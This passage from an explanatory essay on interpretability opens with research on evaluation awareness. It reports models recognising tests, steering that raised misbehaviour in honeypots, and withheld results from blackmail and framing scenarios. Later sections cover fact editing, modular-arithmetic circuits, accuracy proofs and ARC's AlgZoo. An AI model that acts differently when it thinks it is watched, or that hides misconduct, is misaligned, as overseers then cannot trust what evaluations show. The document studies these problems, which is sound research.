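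However, the line also said what the test measured, and that may be the part that matters. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI separated the effect of announcing an evaluation from the effect of stating its objective. They used long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. If Sonnet 4.5 was similar, a vector for "this is a test" might work mainly by changing what the model thought the test was about.

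Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use, by finding decisions in production that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. Researchers therefore cannot safely assume that a model that recognises a test will look better than it really is.

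This kind of comparison would be the best way to settle the question about Sonnet 4.5. If the model misbehaved in genuine situations resembling the honeypots but not in the honeypots, it would have a hidden tendency, regardless of what the vectors do. However, real users rarely give a model a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct, and a developer could hardly set up such a situation without making it artificial.

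Even without such a comparison, the steering experiment gave Anthropic good reason to stop treating 0 per cent as a measure of how the model would behave outside tests, and to build more realistic tests. To justify these steps, Anthropic needed to know only that the intervention worked. It could not use 8 per cent to predict how the model would behave with customers, because the steering may have had side effects and the honeypots contain far more temptation than ordinary work. The 8 per cent figure is not a worst case either, since a vector that nobody tried might have had a larger effect.

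### How the method has fared since

Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised tests so often that the company withheld the full results of one set of scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it did not trust the results to show how the model behaves in real situations.

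Anthropic used a different training procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but the model's remarks about tests still rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker said that in a separate project, his team had gone through the data for an early stage of training and removed every example that mentioned a test, but the remarks still became more common later.

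Steering against test recognition no longer changed Opus 4.5's rate of misbehaviour. Perhaps the new training had taught the model to behave well whether or not it suspected a test, which is what Anthropic wanted. But the vectors could also have stopped capturing the recognition the model relied on. With Sonnet 4.5, the researchers saw an effect and could argue about its cause. When an unexplained intervention has no effect, it is harder to know whether the problem has gone away or the method has stopped working. If steering made the model remark on tests less often, that would show that the vectors still did something, but the model might recognise a test without remarking on it.

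In April 2026 Anthropic again suppressed internal representations of test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview, and tried to measure recognition that the model did not put into words. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company said this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

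By November 2026 Anthropic was scoring how far a model's recognition that it was being tested shaped its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated safety audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

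cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had at least attempted such an estimate. The score cannot replace it, because a judge may connect a thought about tests with a choice that the model would have made anyway. The large effect that peralice found in Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, makes the omission more serious.

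### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Anthropic never claimed to know why its vectors worked. An earlier group offered an explanation for a successful intervention, but the explanation failed a test that seemed to follow directly from it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for the place where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times:

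1. They give it "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. They run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They keep the noise but restore the original activations at a single layer and a single token, and see how much of the probability comes back.

If restoring the activations at one place brings back much of the probability, those activations carry information about the fact. Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring only the MLP parts around the middle layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention parts. The researchers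 concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and that the model retrieves them as it processes the last token of the name.

If so, changing one of those MLPs should change the fact. The researchers treated a matrix of weights, W, inside the MLP as a kind of lookup table. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that stands for the subject, k, gives another list, v, that stands for what the model knows about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they found a new list, v*, that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaced W with

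W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The researchers chose u to minimize the change to the table's other entries.

Meng and colleagues tested the edit on layer 18 with thousands of false statements. Afterwards the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96 per cent of cases when they reworded the question. It still gave the right answer the higher probability for 75 per cent of questions about similar subjects, down from 78 per cent before the edit. Ordinary retraining of a layer on the new statement changed the answer just as reliably, but reduced the score on similar subjects to 40 per cent.

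Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) whether this success confirmed that the facts were stored where tracing had found them. Tracing gives somewhat different results for different facts. If it shows where each fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results and how well edits worked. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the choice of layer alone accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in editing success. Some layers were better for editing than others, whichever fact was involved, and adding the tracing results barely improved the prediction. The researchers then tried other editing tasks, designed to resemble tracing more closely, but even in the most favourable of these, tracing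 explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

The invented review network shows how an edit can work even when made in the wrong place. The network gives "Superb, a delightful film" a score of 3. Changing the final constant from −1 to −5 would lower the score to −1 and make the label negative, even though the constant plays no part in detecting praise. Similarly, each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes.

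In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that tracing can identify different locations depending on whether researchers add noise or substitute another name. Noise may put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. They also found that restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done for the MLPs, can make a location look more important than restoring its layers one at a time does.

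Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that an intervention can change a network's output by activating a normally dormant pathway. They offered this as an explanation for edits like Meng's, which could therefore succeed in layers that play no special part in recalling the fact.

One can defend tracing on the grounds that it identifies which activations carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing identifies which weights can override it. Hase and colleagues accept this distinction, and their results do not rule out a role for the middle layers in recalling facts. The results do remove the support that the edits seemed to give to the explanation. Researchers who can set any weight to any value can produce the same output in many ways, so success with one way is weak evidence of how the network normally produces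 it.

Someone who only wants a model to name the right prime minister may not care why an edit works. They can edit the model and check its answer to differently worded questions. But they should also check whether it gets right the facts that follow from the new one. Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that edited models often failed to adjust related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better in their tests.

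The location matters much more to someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a poison. An edit that makes the model give a harmless answer may leave the original information elsewhere in the network, where a differently worded question or a little further training could recover it. To rule that out, they need to locate all of the information, and neither a successful edit nor a successful trace shows that they have.

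## Small arithmetic networks and their rival explanations

Meng and colleagues could test their explanation only on a sample of facts, because nobody can run a language model on every possible sentence. Researchers who study very small networks trained on arithmetic can run them on every possible question, and mathematicians already understand the task completely. Even so, teams studying the same kind of network have explained it in different ways.

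### How a network adds on a circle

Three hours after 10 o'clock, a clock shows 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding as usual and then subtracting 12 as often as necessary. The same addition can be done with angles on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly improved until it got nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

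According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned to add angles. It places each number on several circles at once. On circle *k*, one step takes up an angle of w_k = 360° × k/113, so the number *a* sits at w_k × a, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry. If the inputs sit at angles A and B on a circle, then

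cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score, and the answer with the highest score is its output:

score(c) = sum over the circles of α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The number α_k is the weight the network gives to circle *k*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest possible score on every circle.

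Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 modulo 113. On circle 14 each step is about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.77 and 0.34 and their sines are 0.64 and 0.94, so the first identity gives

−0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86

This is the cosine of 210.3°, which is where 37 sits on the same circle.

One circle would not be enough, because 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 on circle 14 and gets almost the same score. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five circles. If all five had equal weight, the scores would be as follows.

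| Circle | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation with ablations and measured their effect on the *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values calculated from sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3 per cent, and accuracy did not change.

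The explanation also let them detect progress during training that the network's answers could not reveal. They tracked the five frequencies and found that the network had been building the adding circuit for thousands of passes before its accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network lost what it had memorised.

The work of Nanda and colleagues is a good example of explanatory understanding because they could say why the network gave an answer and predict what would happen if someone removed a circle. Their ablations were also more demanding than those in many studies of language models.

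### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They called the earlier algorithm the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, 12 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line through the centre that passes halfway between 12 and 1, although the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side of the centre from the others. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to.

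The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Even 10 and 3 have a midpoint close to the centre, so the score for the right answer is much lower than it is for 12 and 1. On a single circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It doesn't depend on *c*, so both formulas rank the possible answers in the same order unless the factor is zero, which happens when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

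Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Both added perfectly. In the second network, the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one of that network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have thought 75 per cent was a fairly good fit.

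Zhong and colleagues think the difference comes from what each network design can easily compute. The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. When they gradually increased the role of attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and some seemed to mix the two.

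Many networks used neither. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study. The clock explanation may well be right about the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but a researcher cannot assume that a new network adds in the same way, even if it makes no mistakes.

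### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. On another task, two teams trained the same kind of network in the same way but disagreed about what it was doing.

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a *group*, and combining them *multiplication*. The numbers on a clock also form a group, with addition as the operation.

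Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock explanation to this task. One can represent each shuffle by a *matrix*, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the result with each of the 120 possible answers. If M(a) is the matrix for shuffle *a*, the score for answer *c* is

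score(c) = trace of M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. It is highest when *c* is the correct answer. Addition on a clock is a special case, with matrices that describe rotations.

Scores calculated this way, using two kinds of matrix, explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's own scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the main product matrix from the activations, the loss rose from almost zero to worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on only one input made no difference.

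Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their explanation, a typical unit checks whether the two shuffles together move a card from one particular place to another, say from fifth to first. The set of all shuffles that do this is an example of a *coset*.

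The unit adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the five places the first shuffle moves the card to. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place the second shuffle takes a card from to fill first place. The numbers cancel only if the two places are the same, in which case the card ends up in first place. If the sum is positive, the unit becomes active, and the network can rule out every shuffle that takes the card from its starting place to first place. Another unit with the signs reversed deals with the negative sums. There are 25 possible pairs of starting and final places, and knowing which pairs occur is enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

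Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. The table gives average accuracy after each change.

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers that represent the first and second inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Let units respond to negative sums as well as positive ones | 100% |

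All of this fits the coset explanation. The last change also reduced the loss to a tiny fraction of its original value. That drop makes sense if each unit's role is to detect whether two numbers cancel, but Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect it.

They also argue that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fits theirs equally well. For example, a shuffle of five cards can be written as a five-by-five matrix, in which each cell stands for a possible journey from one position to another and holds a 1 if a card makes that journey and a 0 if not. The main matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' network are a slightly compressed version of this one. For these matrices, the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' formula is the number of cards that the correct answer and the candidate put in the same place, minus a constant. A network that only kept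 track of cosets would therefore produce the scores that the matrix explanation predicts, and a researcher could extract the matrices from its activations.

Researchers still disagree about how the network gets from the two inputs to the combined shuffle. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues could not settle this, because they removed information about the result that the network would need under either explanation.

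### Testing an explanation by proving something with it

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. The proof is a calculation that guarantees, for example, that the network is right on at least 95 per cent of all inputs.

Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is, without understanding it, by running it on every input. The result is exact, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than the first and guarantees much higher accuracy than the second.

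Suppose someone claims that a network's score for each candidate answer c to a + b modulo 113 depends only on a + b − c. If this were exactly true, checking 0 + 0 would settle all 12,769 sums, because the correct answer would win by the same margin every time. Real networks fit this pattern only approximately, so the proof also has to limit how far the actual scores can be from the ideal ones. If the differences are too small to erase the winning margin, the answer is still right. Anything the explanation leaves out or gets wrong loosens this limit, because the proof must allow for the most damage the unexplained part could do. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee, but it can't make it false.

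An ablation is a less demanding test of an explanation. If the network still works, the explanation may be right, or it may be that the value that replaced the unexplained part happened to be harmless.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The proofs that used more of this explanation were shorter, but the accuracy they guaranteed was lower.

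| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the patterns found in those paths | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees fell because the patterns were only approximately true. When proofs were the same length, networks that followed the simple pattern of attention more closely tended to get better guarantees. This supports using the guarantee to measure faithfulness, but even in the kind of proof that showed the relationship most clearly, how closely networks followed the pattern accounted for only about 40 per cent of the variation in their guarantees.

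### What the proofs showed about shuffles

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the dispute about shuffles. They first re-examined the networks and found a pattern that both teams had missed. The network typically uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle moves these points onto one another. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, counting a point paired with itself, has its own unit or small group of units.

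This accounts for what both earlier teams saw, since a unit built this way uses a single kind of matrix and gives the same value to every shuffle in a coset. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks often learned one kind of four-by-four matrix but much less often learned another that seemed just as simple. Under the new explanation, the first kind needs only 5 points and 25 units, while the second needs at least 10 points and 100 units.

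If the pattern holds exactly, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, so a single run checks the idealised network on all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues wrote a proof based on this and tried it on 100 trained networks. Checking the proof took about a third as long as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation alone, because it does not cover how the units carry out the multiplication.

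The new proof also guaranteed close to nothing for most of the other networks. Wu and colleagues examined them and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their explanation. Some were missing certain pairs of points. In others, a quantity varied between units when it should have been constant, and these networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network known not to fit the coset explanation. The effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions' success was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although their failure could have counted against it.

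The proofs therefore strongly supported the new explanation for about half of the networks, but did not refute the older ones. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset explanation into a proof, and that this step always involves some judgement. A good guarantee also doesn't show that an explanation is the only possible one, because someone else might describe the same weights differently and prove just as much.

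Scale is a bigger obstacle because a proof has to assume that small unexplained errors in one part of the network add to those in the next in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that even in a one-layer network, this assumption could make the proof's error bound far larger than the real error and the guarantee worthless. They suggest settling for estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has since proposed a numerical test of full understanding that relies on estimates instead of proofs.

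### Whether all these networks share one algorithm

If every network that learns a task uses the same algorithm, researchers need to explain that algorithm only once. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished a strong version of this idea, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which the networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. They rejected the strong version because networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different sets of matrices. The pizza algorithm seems to be evidence against the weak version too.

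*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless argues that a single abstract algorithm covers modular addition. This could be compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, depending on how abstract the description is. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on several circles and combine the results from all of them to choose an answer. That description may be detailed enough to explain why networks use several circles. But it doesn't predict that a pizza network will give the right answer a lower score when its inputs are nearly opposite each other on a circle, so it cannot replace the two more specific explanations.

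Similar patterns have appeared in quite different networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model learned to add numbers shown as pictures. In the simplest version of the task, where each number had only one picture, the model also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number used all frequencies about equally, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this difference was a result of how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If we put the numbers on a six-hour clock in that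 order, starting from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 4 is at position 4. Adding the positions gives 6, which is the same as position 0, where 1 is, and 2 × 4 is indeed 1 modulo 7. When the 2026 paper analysed the network with the numbers in this kind of order, it found that only a few frequencies stood out and that the network was doing addition on a circle.

The 2024 measurements were correct, but they made a simple mechanism look complicated. When researchers find no structure in a network, they may be describing it in unsuitable terms. Mathematicians already knew of a better ordering in this case, but they probably don't know of a comparable description for most of what a large language model does.

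*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to predict, before training, where a network will end up. It uses tasks similar to Stander and colleagues', and its construction needs only the group's multiplication table and the way the group rearranges the inputs. Such predictions are a harder test than explaining a trained network, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. They would still need to be specific. We could predict that a network will use certain circles, for example, without knowing whether it adds by the clock or the pizza algorithm.

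### Choosing between explanations that predict equally well

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with the dispute about shuffles and ask what could justify preferring one explanation to another. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include fitting existing data, predicting new data, connecting separate observations, appealing to general laws and being simple.

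Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*. A poor explanation is easy to patch whenever a new result contradicts it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the virtue using the quantity

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity. A patch that complicates the explanation increases the quantity only if it makes the data more probable by enough to outweigh the added complexity. When two explanations give the data the same probability, the simpler one scores higher.

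Simplicity is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss measuring it by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and they accept that different measures may rank explanations differently. The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows. Wu and colleagues' explanation is short for someone who knows group theory but quite long for anyone else.

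The simplest explanation can also be wrong. Nearly half of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks did not fit the simplest assumption, that all of them worked in the same way. Training usually penalises large weights, which gives some reason to expect simple solutions, but it doesn't always reach them. An explanation's ability to predict new results is a better guide than its simplicity, though it isn't decisive. The coset explanation correctly predicted what would happen when units could respond to negative sums, but it left out much of how the network worked.

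Often, two explanations predict equally well only because nobody has looked for a case where their predictions differ. The clock and pizza algorithms both give the right answer to every sum, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by comparing the scores for pairs of numbers that were close together with the scores for pairs that were far apart. They had to think of the pizza algorithm before they could design that comparison. A team with only one explanation in mind can run many successful interventions without running the one that would distinguish that explanation from a rival.

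Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues each had an explanation, interventions that came out as expected, and a network whose every answer they could check. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted to know which parts the network needed, but they wanted to know how it combined two shuffles, and neither team had fully worked that out. Checking for the two properties that their explanations described would not have revealed the gap, because all of Wu and colleagues' networks had both. Wu and colleagues noticed it only when they tried to prove that the networks were accurate and could not do so for about half of them.

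## AlgZoo: a numerical test of full understanding

Because proofs of accuracy do not scale to large networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group that does theoretical research, tests explanations with estimates instead. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks on which other researchers can try the same test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), and each does a simple task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they failed to understand one with 432 despite working hard on it.

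A network isn't hard to understand just because it has many parameters. The invented review network has 20,009 parameters, about fourteen times as many as the largest network in AlgZoo, but one line is enough to describe it because its weights follow a regular pattern, which training rarely produces.

ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This isn't quite conclusive, since a large model could do a task in a tidier way than sixteen neurons can. Still, researchers who cannot explain a network with 432 parameters have little reason to expect that they can explain one with billions.

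### Estimating accuracy from the weights

Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if someone deduces it from the network's structure instead, and treats such an estimate as an explanation of why the network does well. Some of these explanations are very poor. For example, a researcher who has not looked at the weights can estimate that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time.

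ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose average output should be 0 according to a crude analysis. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An opinion pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate changes to 1 for only those 100 inputs and stays at 0 for the rest, until someone finds a reason in the weights to expect otherwise. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". His rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what you have already seen.

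ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The easier test compares their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, the typical error after *N* random runs is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The 432-parameter network is 95.3 per cent accurate, so estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computing as those runs has to come about as close. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of the network. Researchers can make these versions with little computing by adding noise to the network's weights.

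ARC conjectures that this is always possible. According to its *matching sampling principle*, every type of network has a mechanistic method that does at least as well as random sampling when given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of weights. In the first version of the principle, the "explanation" could contain the right answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the method to answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

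The argument for the principle is that a large departure from what a simple analysis predicts is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some structure in the network must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it. That is a reason to look for structure, but nobody has proved that the structure always has a short description.

If the principle is true, the practical benefit could be large. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. A researcher who knows this can measure each probability separately and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. That takes about three million runs in total, compared with the roughly 10¹⁸ needed to see a single catastrophe.

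### Counting what remains surprising

ARC's stricter test is *surprise accounting*. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by ARC's Jacob Hilton, introduces it with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations.

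Hilton measures how surprising this is in *bits*. Correctly calling one coin toss is worth one bit, and an event with probability *p* is worth log₂(1/p) bits. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have gone either way, so the result is worth 256 bits. An explanation can reduce this, but anything in the explanation that could easily have been otherwise also counts:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

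For example, someone may notice that the last gate is an OR gate. That adds one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now accounts for only 0.415 bits.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
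| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the three facts imply that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. The last gate therefore always receives a statement and its negation, one of which must be true.

This resembles the trade-off between fit and complexity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to define an explanation that is hard to vary, but ARC also specifies when to stop. If randomly chosen weights would produce a network this good only once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, training did 40 bits of *optimisation* to find it. ARC says that researchers fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that selected it. At that point they have no reason to expect a better explanation.

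If a network has memorised a list of facts, Hilton accepts the list itself as an explanation, even if it is dull, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

### A network with two neurons

One of ARC's networks finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is just the smaller one. It is a *recurrent* network, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and combines each with its activations from the previous step. ARC built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. If we call the neurons A and B, and *x* is the number the network has just read, then

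new A = x − A + B, or zero if that is negative

new B = −x + A − B, or zero if that is negative

After the second number, the score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second position is B − A. The model's answer is the position with the higher score.

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1. Both neurons start at zero. After the network reads 3, A is 3 and B is 0. After it reads 1, A would be −2, so it becomes 0, and B becomes 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

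The handmade network needs two neurons because neither can hold a negative number. Neuron A stores the first number if it is positive, and neuron B stores its absolute value if it is negative, so A − B equals the first number either way. After the next step, A − B equals the second number minus the first. This is positive exactly when the first number is smaller, so the network is always right unless the numbers are equal.

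The trained version has the same design, with ten weights, but picks the wrong position about once in 13,000 pairs. To explain why it does so well, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the weights on the input were 1 and −1, which doesn't affect the scores. The second position's score minus the first's is then

a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the possible pairs into six regions. In four of them, the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two regions contain the pairs whose numbers are nearly equal. There a₀ and a₁ must also be nearly equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

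The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are about that close. For numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, this happens in about one of every 13,000 pairs (2π × 2,048), which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few steps, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

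- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four easier regions
- 22 bits for the close match in the other two regions, since a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ is worth 11 bits

The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left to explain. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, because it probably took optimisation to make a₀ and a₁ so nearly equal. However, ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

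The total also depends on how one divides up the explanation. Swapping the two neurons leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a second pattern of signs would work equally well, and one could reasonably count 13 bits for the first item instead of 14. One bit hardly matters here, but in a larger network such choices could together determine whether an explanation passes.

ARC reached this explanation by checking the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so as lists get longer, an explanation of this kind would soon take more bits to write down than the weights. It could not pass the test, because the amount of optimisation done in training cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights.

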